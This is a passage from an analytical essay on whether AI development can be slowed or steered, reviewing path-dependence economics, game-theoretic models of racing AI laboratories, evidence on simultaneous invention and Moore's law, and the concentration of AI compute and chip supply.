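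In a simpler example of Arthur's, all adopters are alike. The first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B, so she takes A, and so does everyone after her. But B improves faster as it gains users, and if everyone's payoff depends on the final number of users, B would serve them better once there were more than thirty. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that adopters who knew these payoffs would look ahead and choose B. If adopters did not know them, a company that owned B could pay the first customers to join and recover the money from later ones. Arthur had excluded this possibility by assuming that both technologies are open to all and that nobody controls them.

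The reply about ownership is stronger than the reply about foresight. A person who expects everyone else to take A still does best by taking A, even if she knows that B would be better for all of them. Arthur noted that expectations about others' choices can make lock-in worse. An owner with money can overcome lock-in but will do so only for a profit, and nobody earns much by persuading people to use less of something.

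The history of video recorders shows that a technology's owner can overturn a rival's early lead. Sony began selling its Betamax in April 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market until RCA introduced a machine using the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977. VHS's larger cassette could record for longer at the same quality. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by more than two to one in the United States by mid-1979. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. In terms of Arthur's formula, the difference in what the machines themselves offered buyers was large compared with what buyers gained from other users. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 laboratory test in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan likewise found no case of participants staying with an inferior product. However, a laboratory market cannot easily reproduce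 years of training and equipment.

Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* gives Facebook against Myspace and Google against AltaVista as examples of markets where a company that gets ahead may lock in its position. But Myspace and AltaVista were ahead first. Users left them for better or more fashionable sites, and few of them gave up social networks or search engines altogether. A company's lead may therefore be fragile even when people keep using that kind of product. Experimenters have since asked social media users separately whether they would rather have no such product at all.

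### The hardware lottery

Increasing returns can also affect which ideas researchers pursue. For many years, few AI researchers worked on neural networks, programs that learn from data by adjusting large numbers of internal values. These programs need huge amounts of simple arithmetic, which ordinary processors did too slowly. Graphics chips, developed largely for video games, could do many of these calculations at once, and neural networks run on them overtook rival methods in the early 2010s. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this the hardware lottery. In her 2020 essay of that name, she argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

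Success then brought increasing returns. Companies designed chips and software for neural networks, which made the networks cheaper to use and so attracted more researchers. A method that needs a different kind of calculation now starts far behind, even if it might eventually be safer or more efficient. An early buyer or funder of other chips might have changed this.

The losses from lock-in are difficult to estimate. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have been better than petrol cars if engineers had developed them as thoroughly. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that a similar claim about electric cars could be neither proved nor refuted, because nobody can know what research that never took place would have discovered. The same is true of claims about neglected methods in AI.

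### Direction and pace

All these cases concern which technology people adopt. Arthur's model cannot show that the pace of adoption is beyond control, because he assumes the pace. Every adopter must take A or B when her old equipment wears out, and she cannot repair it, wait or do without. A tax on both technologies would change nothing in the model, but only because he leaves out the choice the tax would affect. Progress can also continue despite lock-in. *Path Dependence and Growth* models an economy that keeps growing as a whole even though individual industries may become stuck with their technologies.

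Suppose that adopters in the earlier example could also keep their old equipment, which is worth 9 to them. Without a tax, the first adopter chooses her favourite technology, which is worth 10 to her. A tax of 2 on both new technologies reduces this to 8, so she keeps her old equipment, and so does everyone after her for as long as the tax lasts. If the government waits until A has 20 users, A is worth 20 to the next type R adopter, and only a tax of more than 11 would deter her. Increasing returns therefore raise the tax needed to slow a technology late, just as they raise the cost of redirecting one. A small tax is enough early on because a product that fails to attract its first users does not become more valuable to later ones.

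## Models of competition between developers

Premise 4 is that no actor can stop all the others. Even if that is true, developers might still restrain one another if they would all be safer going slowly. Economists and philosophers have examined this possibility with game theory. Their models specify the choices open to each developer and what each gets from every combination of choices, and each developer acts on what it expects the others to do.

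### A two-developer game

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to race or hold back. The table shows one developer's payoffs, first without any danger and then with a chance of a catastrophe that lowers each developer's payoff by 30.

| One developer | The other | Payoff without danger | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff with danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 0 | 3 |
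| Races | Holds back | 5 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0.10 | −3 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 0.12 | −2.6 |

Without the danger, racing is better for each developer whatever the other does. A developer that races gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Promises to hold back would not help, even with proof that the other was keeping its promise, because each would still gain by breaking its own. A penalty for racing would have to be more than 2 to change this.

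When the payoffs include the danger, a developer whose rival holds back gets 3 by also holding back and only 2 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual racing is also stable, because a developer that stops alone gets −3 instead of −2.6. It loses its profits, and its rival's racing still exposes it to most of the danger.

Each developer's best choice now depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. Restraint is better if that probability is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. A developer that sees its rival holding back has no reason to race, so inspection can work without any penalty.

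The kind of game the developers are in depends on the size of the loss from the catastrophe. With the same probabilities, racing is always the better choice if the loss is below 20, and holding back is always better if it is above 50. Between 20 and 50, either outcome can be stable.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances by giving up safety. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

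A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability are large compared with anything a team can gain by cutting safety, so skill matters more than risk-taking.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also loses ε/n, because disaster is now more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). Armstrong and colleagues solve two other cases in a similar way. In the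 table, x is a team's own capability and Δ is the leading team's advantage over the second.

| What teams know | Safety of the winner | Probability of disaster | Probability of disaster at higher µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), for µ < en | 0 |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], for µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)], for µ < e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

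Safety cannot exceed 1, which is why the formulas change when µ is high. For µ = 2, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Only teams with low capability take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

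The effect of information is less intuitive. Teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team cuts safety to compensate if it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead if it knows a rival is close behind. The risk is usually higher when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. An exception is the case of two teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, where the risk is 67 per cent if they know everyone's capability and 78 per cent if they know only their own.

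No team in this model can pause or leave the competition, so the model assumes premise 4 and calculates how much danger follows from it. But the danger depends on things that people can change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by merging, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and when there is no enmity (e = 0), no team has any reason to cut safety.

### When growth justifies the risk

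Developers may race because they think the benefits are worth the danger, so a fast race does not prove that they are trapped. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), models the choice without rivals. A single planner, who values everyone's welfare equally, must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might end humanity.

Suppose consumption grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year of use carries a risk δ of extinction. The planner should keep running the AI until v = g/δ, where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, v is about 6, because Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each a year. As people become richer, v rises, since they have more to lose and need extra consumption less.

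Jones sets g at 10 per cent. If δ is 1 per cent, the planner runs the AI until v reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, this takes 40 years. In that time consumption grows 55-fold, and the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If δ is 2 per cent, g/δ is only 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so the planner stops at once.

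The answer is just as sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At 2, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume. With a coefficient of 2 and δ at 1 per cent, the planner runs the AI for 4.5 years instead of 40 and accepts a 4 per cent risk.

In a second version, the planner faces the risk only once, when the AI is switched on. With a coefficient of 2, the planner would accept a risk of at most 4.9 per cent for growth of 10 per cent a year, and at most 7.1 per cent even for infinite consumption. If the AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk at 10 per cent growth would rise to 29 per cent, because longer lives do not lose their value in the way that extra consumption does.

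Jones describes his two values of δ as "completely made up". He also leaves out the possibility that safety research could lower the risk if the planner waited. Still, the model implies that people with little to consume should accept more risk than rich people, because they gain more from growth. Governments could therefore disagree about how fast to go even if they agreed about the danger and trusted each other completely, so better inspection would not remove this source of conflict.

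### Pacing without a government

In the two-developer game and the model of Armstrong and colleagues, developers choose only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutions' readiness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either firm exceeds it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

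A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting at the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual risks. They find three ranges, shown here with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5:

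| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Universal racing is stable, and permanent pacing is not |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is stable, and universal racing is not |

In the lowest range, each firm earns more if both race than if both pace, even after allowing for disaster, so the firms prefer the race and are not trapped in it. The public may not prefer it, since the firms count only their own lost profits. If the firms also counted other people's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

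The middle range resembles the two-developer game with danger. If the effective hazard is 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, two firms that start level at the threshold would each earn 16 per cent more by pacing permanently than by racing. But in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival never does loses about 1.5 per cent.

When firms pace, the leader stops until its rival catches up, and then both advance at the speed of the threshold. Under some conditions, the firms can enforce this themselves by threatening to race forever if either breaks the arrangement. But if safety is far enough behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and would itself be dangerous while capability remained above the threshold.

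Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but may not rule out a race. If the danger rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a race among all the firms can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where firms can hide their progress until they release a model, so a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, if there is also a low enough limit on the hazard, pacing survives only when the delay before the rival notices is short. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values above, their formula gives about 0.6 units of time as the longest delay that pacing can survive, where one unit is the time a firm at full speed needs to gain one unit of capability. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow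 their internal work.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals' capabilities increased the danger. But the teams in their model choose a level of safety only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use it to detect cheating and respond. The benefit of transparency therefore depends on whether developers have time to react.

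### One laboratory's restraint and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition between a variable number of laboratories. It covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to research that makes models more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a laboratory's chances of winning.

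Each extra month of delay gives safety research more time, which can lower the total hazard. A racing laboratory accepts another month only if it lowers the hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning. With three laboratories, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the month must lower the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points.

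If a single rule binds all the laboratories, they accept a month's delay even if it reduces the danger by only r, or 0.25 points. Together they count all the danger that speed creates, whereas each laboratory acting alone counts only a third of it. Speed also no longer affects who wins the prize, because they all finish at the same time.

| Case | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
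| Four or five laboratories race | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three, under a common rule that allows at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

If only one of three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut the share of compute they spend on this research from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement the common rule would bring. So premise 4 is true in this model, because one laboratory cannot stop the others, but its restraint does slow them and makes everyone safer.

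Gan argues that a voluntary pledge by all three laboratories would not last, because each could gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful for part of the range they consider, because their firms can watch each other and retaliate, while Gan's laboratories choose one speed and keep it. Which model fits better depends on how quickly real laboratories could detect a broken pledge.

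Publishing research can also slow the laboratories in Gan's model. If each published every finding about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger that its research added, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Joy worried that anyone can copy ideas, but in this model copying removes the reward for being first. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave out findings, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which the model omits.

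Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety controls and audits but not speed. If such measures raised the share of compute spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The laboratories would also race faster, raising capability research to 75 per cent of their compute.

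### Six rules for pacing

A common rule needs a quantity that inspectors can check. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), compares six rules, most based on proposals by the AI Futures Project.

| Rule | What the laboratory must do | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research | How the laboratory classifies its compute |
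| Pause for customers | Stop all research and use all compute to serve customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Pause for safety | Stop capability research and move its compute to safety research | That the freed compute really goes to safety |
| Lag on research models | Use only models that are some months old for capability research | Which models the researchers use |
| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety research | How the laboratory classifies its compute |
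| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the monthly hazard would exceed a limit | The hazard itself |

Only a risk ceiling limits the danger, and it does so by letting the delay vary. The other rules set the timetable or leave it alone. A regulator might want to limit both danger and delay, so that a rival cannot overtake, but Gan shows that nobody can guarantee both limits without knowing how productive safety research is.

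In Gan's example, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety knowledge. Its hazard would have to be halved nearly six times to fall below the ceiling. At the productivity he assumes, a laboratory doing only safety research would need 17.2 months to achieve this. The regulator allows 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 for delay. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, the work would take more than 30 months, and no rule could keep both promises.

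Gan also describes a policy under which the laboratory would keep both promises if productivity were at least 69 per cent of the assumed value. The laboratory does only safety research for a year, while its stock of chips grows fourfold. It can then repeat the original programme of capability research with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At 69 per cent productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers get nothing until takeoff ends, so they lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services.

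This model does not include the rival. The one-year delay comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up, and a closer rival would leave less time.

A government that cannot risk any delay could still steer AI development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any capability. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff.

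### Which results depend on assumed numbers

The 18 months and the 75 per cent in Gan's papers are inputs rather than findings. They come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as do the number of companies and the estimate from which he derives the productivity of safety research. Because the three papers share these inputs, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, and chooses κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize must reward speed for laboratories to race this fast, but not that competition makes them do so. With κ half as large, takeoff would last 29.4 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 per cent.

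Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the probability to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the probability at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ makes the laboratories choose to spend half their compute on this research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, but he argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

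The length of the takeoff matters less. If it would last 36 months at full speed instead of 18, a common rule lengthens it to 84 months and leaves a 4 per cent probability of catastrophe. The bounds of 57 and 69 per cent on the productivity of safety research also stay the same if the assumed risk at full speed is lower, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

Other results hold without these numbers. In Gan's formula, a racing laboratory requires a larger reduction in danger than a common rule does whenever there are at least two laboratories and a prize for speed. The three ranges in Fudenberg and Koh's model also appear for any values of α, β and g that satisfy the model's assumptions, but determining which range the real industry is in would require an estimate of the hazard.

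The most important unknown is how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured. If it did not reduce the hazard at all, delay in Gan's model would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and neither racing laboratories nor a common rule would slow development.

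## What statistics show about invention, computing costs and AI investment

Game theory can predict what developers would do under given incentives, but not whether one developer's absence would matter. Premise 1 implies that it usually would not. If progress is the sum of many small acts, most inventions should have had several possible inventors, and the trend should continue when any one of them drops out.

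### Simultaneous invention

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and four astronomers observed sunspots in 1611. The list also includes looser matches, such as Kant and Laplace, who both proposed that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, but did so 41 years apart, with Laplace giving more scientific detail.

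Robert Merton, another sociologist, later assembled 264 such cases from 1600 to 1950, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025). He called them multiples. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his boldest claim, that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so the ones that need a special explanation are those only one person made. Henry Cavendish, for example, made many discoveries that remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

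Merton thought talent still mattered. In his view, a genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would eventually make the same discoveries between them, so losing a genius would delay those discoveries. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) adds a condition that people who cite his lists tend to leave out, which is that a discovery is inevitable only if enough capable people work on the problem. Nobody knows how many that is, because historians record those who succeeded and rarely those who tried and failed.

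Suppose that 20 teams work on a problem and each has a 10 per cent chance of solving it within five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent, and the chance that two or more succeed is 61 per cent, so the discovery will probably look inevitable afterwards. With three teams, the chance of any success is only 27 per cent. Merton worried that funding agencies that support a single team to avoid duplication might miss the discovery for a time. By the same reasoning, someone who wanted to delay a discovery could try to reduce the number of teams working on it.

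The lists also have a selection problem. Their compilers looked for multiples and did not count the inventions that had only one inventor, so the lists prove that independent discovery happens but not that it is common. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that start from a whole population of ideas:

| Evidence | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 academic scientists in 1966 | About 2.5% of projects |
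| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | At most 5.6% |
| American patents with rival claims to the same invention | About 0.02% |

Clancy inferred the first figure from the survey, in which 1.2 per cent of the scientists said that somebody had already beaten them to their current result. Clancy doubled this share, assuming that the scientists were on average halfway through their projects. The patent figure counts only disputes that the patent office decided.

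If a scientist drops an idea, and the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. But important ideas attract more people. Among proteins, the most popular group received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the annual chance for an important idea is 10 per cent, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years falls to 12 per cent. These calculations are rough, and the annual chance may change as the surrounding knowledge grows.

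*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), a much larger study, tends to support Merton. Li, Lin and Wu searched more than 40 million articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later authors cited them in its place, and found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples. Their standard is looser than Merton's, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. They also found that the number of discoverers has a long tail. Merton's statistical model treated discoveries as independent events, which would make very large groups of co-discoverers extremely rare. One would expect a long tail if scientists crowd into a few promising problems, and it fits Clancy's evidence that redundancy is concentrated in the important ideas.

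*Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that names 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, but concedes that a convincing proof of inevitability would require rerunning history. Wars have come closest to this. After 1914, scientists' citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent relative to their earlier share, and the two sides' topics grew further apart in each year of the war. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems.

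Clancy concludes that the broad development of knowledge is robust, but its details are not. He thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people work on them. His conclusion supports premise 1 for inventions that many people are pursuing. It also leaves a good deal of room for steering, since different researchers would have filled in different details.

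However, all of this evidence concerns what happens when one inventor is missing and the others carry on as before. A law, a shortage of money or a lack of equipment affects all the possible inventors together. If twenty teams depend on the same funder, for example, one decision by that funder could stop them all.

### Who paid for Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. Ten years later he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for about four decades. People cite this trend more often than any other as evidence that computing advances by itself.

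Chipmakers worked to a plan, though. In the early 1990s the American industry began publishing a joint roadmap, and by the end of the decade companies in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had joined. For each coming generation of chips, the roadmap listed what the printing equipment, materials and testing methods would have to achieve, and by when. A chip factory relies on many suppliers for its hundreds of process steps. A supplier that was ready two years early would have had nobody to sell to, so Moore's forecast was useful as a common date for all of them. Waldrop (2016), in *The Chips Are Down for Moore's Law*, reported that the industry was about to stop planning around the doubling, as heat and cost made each further step less worthwhile.

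Maintaining this pace also took many more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) treats the growth rate of chip density as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. Density grew by about 35 per cent a year throughout, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had therefore fallen by a factor of 18, or nearly 7 per cent a year.

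With the research staff of 1971 and the research productivity of 2014, density would have grown by about 2 per cent a year, doubling in 36 years instead of two. This exaggerates how much progress would have slowed if the industry had never expanded its research, because slower progress would have left more easy improvements to make. But the steady growth on the graph clearly depended on steeply rising research spending, which companies had to decide on again for every generation of chips.

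In the early 2000s more than twenty companies could make the most advanced logic chips, but most eventually stopped. GlobalFoundries was one of the last to leave, abandoning its 7-nanometre process in 2018 because it could not justify the cost. That left TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Those three carried on, as premise 4 would predict. But because only three companies now pay for the trend, it is no longer the sum of countless small acts, even if countless small purchases provide the revenue.

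A defender of the momentum argument can accept all this and plausibly reply that somebody will always pay for the next generation as long as it earns a profit. This is why the trend lasted so long, but it also means the trend depends on prices and expected sales, which taxes, subsidies and export controls can change.

### Does time or production make technology cheaper?

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik, 2013) tested several proposed laws of falling cost on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware. It fitted each law to the data up to a past date, then compared the law's forecasts with the costs that followed.

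Two of the laws bear directly on restraint. The first generalises Moore's law and makes cost a function of time t:

C(t) = C₀e^(−mt)

The second is Wright's law, after an engineer who studied aircraft production in the 1930s. It makes cost a function of x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

C(x) = Bx^(−w)

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was close behind. Nagy and colleagues found that the two are hard to separate because production tends to grow exponentially too. If x grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law becomes a constant multiplied by e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg, so past costs would follow the same curve under either law.

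The two laws have very different implications if people try to slow the technology. Suppose a device costs $100, total production doubles every two years, and each doubling lowers the cost by 20 per cent. The table shows the cost after ten years if the government does nothing, if a tax slows the growth of production, and if production stops.

| Total production | Cost if only production matters | Cost if only time matters | Cost if each accounts for half |
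|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | $33 | $33 | $33 |
| Doubles every four years | $57 | $33 | $43 |
| Stops growing | $100 | $33 | $57 |

If a device's cost fell only with time, buyers could do nothing about the trend, whereas if it fell only with production, nobody could make the device cheaper without making more of it. Ordinary sales data cannot separate the two effects, because low prices also cause high sales.

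Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used the Second World War to get around this. The American government ordered weapons to fight the war, not because they had become cheap, so output rose largely independently of cost. They estimated that growing experience accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs and a general trend over time for the other half. The last column of the table is therefore probably the most realistic, although wartime factories differ from chip factories. The general trend also depends partly on human decisions, since it includes research that other industries and governments paid for.

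### Competition between states

Allan Dafoe argued that military and economic competition pushes societies towards powerful technologies even when each society is free to refuse them. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad test the related idea that countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread more evenly among states.

In their model, a government decides how strongly to support a new technology. Established firms offer it money or votes to block the technology, and consumers offer the same to allow it. The country may also enter a dispute with another state of unknown strength. When states are closely matched, disputes are more likely to turn into conflicts, and a little extra strength is more likely to decide the outcome. The government then has more reason to favour the technology, and the firms have less reason to oppose it, because they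 too would suffer from a defeat.

The data cover 20 technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Milner and Solstad measure adoption as the yearly change in the logarithm of units per person. They measure the concentration of power with a standard index:

S = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here n is the number of states and πᵢ is the average of state i's shares of the world's population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel. S is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if a single state has everything. In practice it varied between 0.22 and 0.42.

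In the main regression, which uses 82,567 observations, a fall of 0.04 in the index (one standard deviation) goes with adoption growing by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26 per cent. At the higher rate, the number of units per person doubles in about 12 years instead of 16. Competition appears to have a substantial effect, but countries also adopted technology at an appreciable rate when there was less competition.

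The number of observations makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the index has only one value per year, shared by every country and technology observed that year. Milner and Solstad's second test, which uses one worldwide average for each of 188 years, better reflects how much information there is. Concentration alone accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in that series. Adding the average level of democracy shrinks the estimated effect by about a third, but it remains clear. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. Milner and Solstad acknowledge that this relation in time does not establish cause and effect.

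Two further results are consistent with Dafoe's account. Leaving out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign rival, increases the effect by about 20 per cent. The data also show no link between concentration and the pace of invention for these 20 technologies. Competition seems to have influenced how fast countries adopted existing technologies.

In Sweden, for example, parliament had by 1853 been rejecting state money for railways for more than 25 years, and attempts to build them with private capital had failed. Large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. After the Crimean War broke out, a leading supporter compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to build them. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on railways.

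Domestic resistance to technology is evidently common and often effective. The Swedish opponents delayed a very useful technology for decades and lost only because of a foreign war. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread between countries.

The study provides little evidence about technologies that countries refused for good, because Milner and Solstad chose these 20 partly because many countries had used them. Any technology that most governments kept out would not appear in the data. They also suggest that restraint may be easier when power is concentrated, because a few strong states can agree to withhold a technology from the rest. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear technology.

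### A few budgets and many users

Artificial intelligence combines very dispersed work with the very concentrated work of training frontier models. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost of such runs would rise from $100 million to over $1 billion in three years. Chips and other hardware made up roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of the models they examined closely, and staff made up most of the rest. Electricity was only 2 to 6 per cent.

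Few organisations can keep up with such growth. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI lead in the United States, and a small group of Chinese companies follows. Much of the money comes from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, whose combined capital spending exceeded $200 billion in 2024. Much of that went to data centres, and their budgets have risen steeply since.

The data centres are concentrated as well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing systems built since 2019. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost and power consumption doubled every year. Companies owned about 40 per cent of the computing power in the sample in 2019 and 80 per cent in 2025. About three-quarters of the sample's computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The sample includes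 only part of the world's capacity, so the shares are approximate. In early 2025 the largest system was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips that cost about $7 billion.

There are even fewer suppliers further up the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models, TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on ASML's machines. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (Varas et al., 2021) reports that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and South Korea had the other 8 per cent. Some of these companies could delay the whole industry on their own, and so could the governments with authority over them.

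By contrast, 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week by October 2025, according to OpenAI. Most of them had found that it helped with a letter, some homework or a piece of code. This is a clear example of premise 2, and no one would notice if a single user refused to use it.

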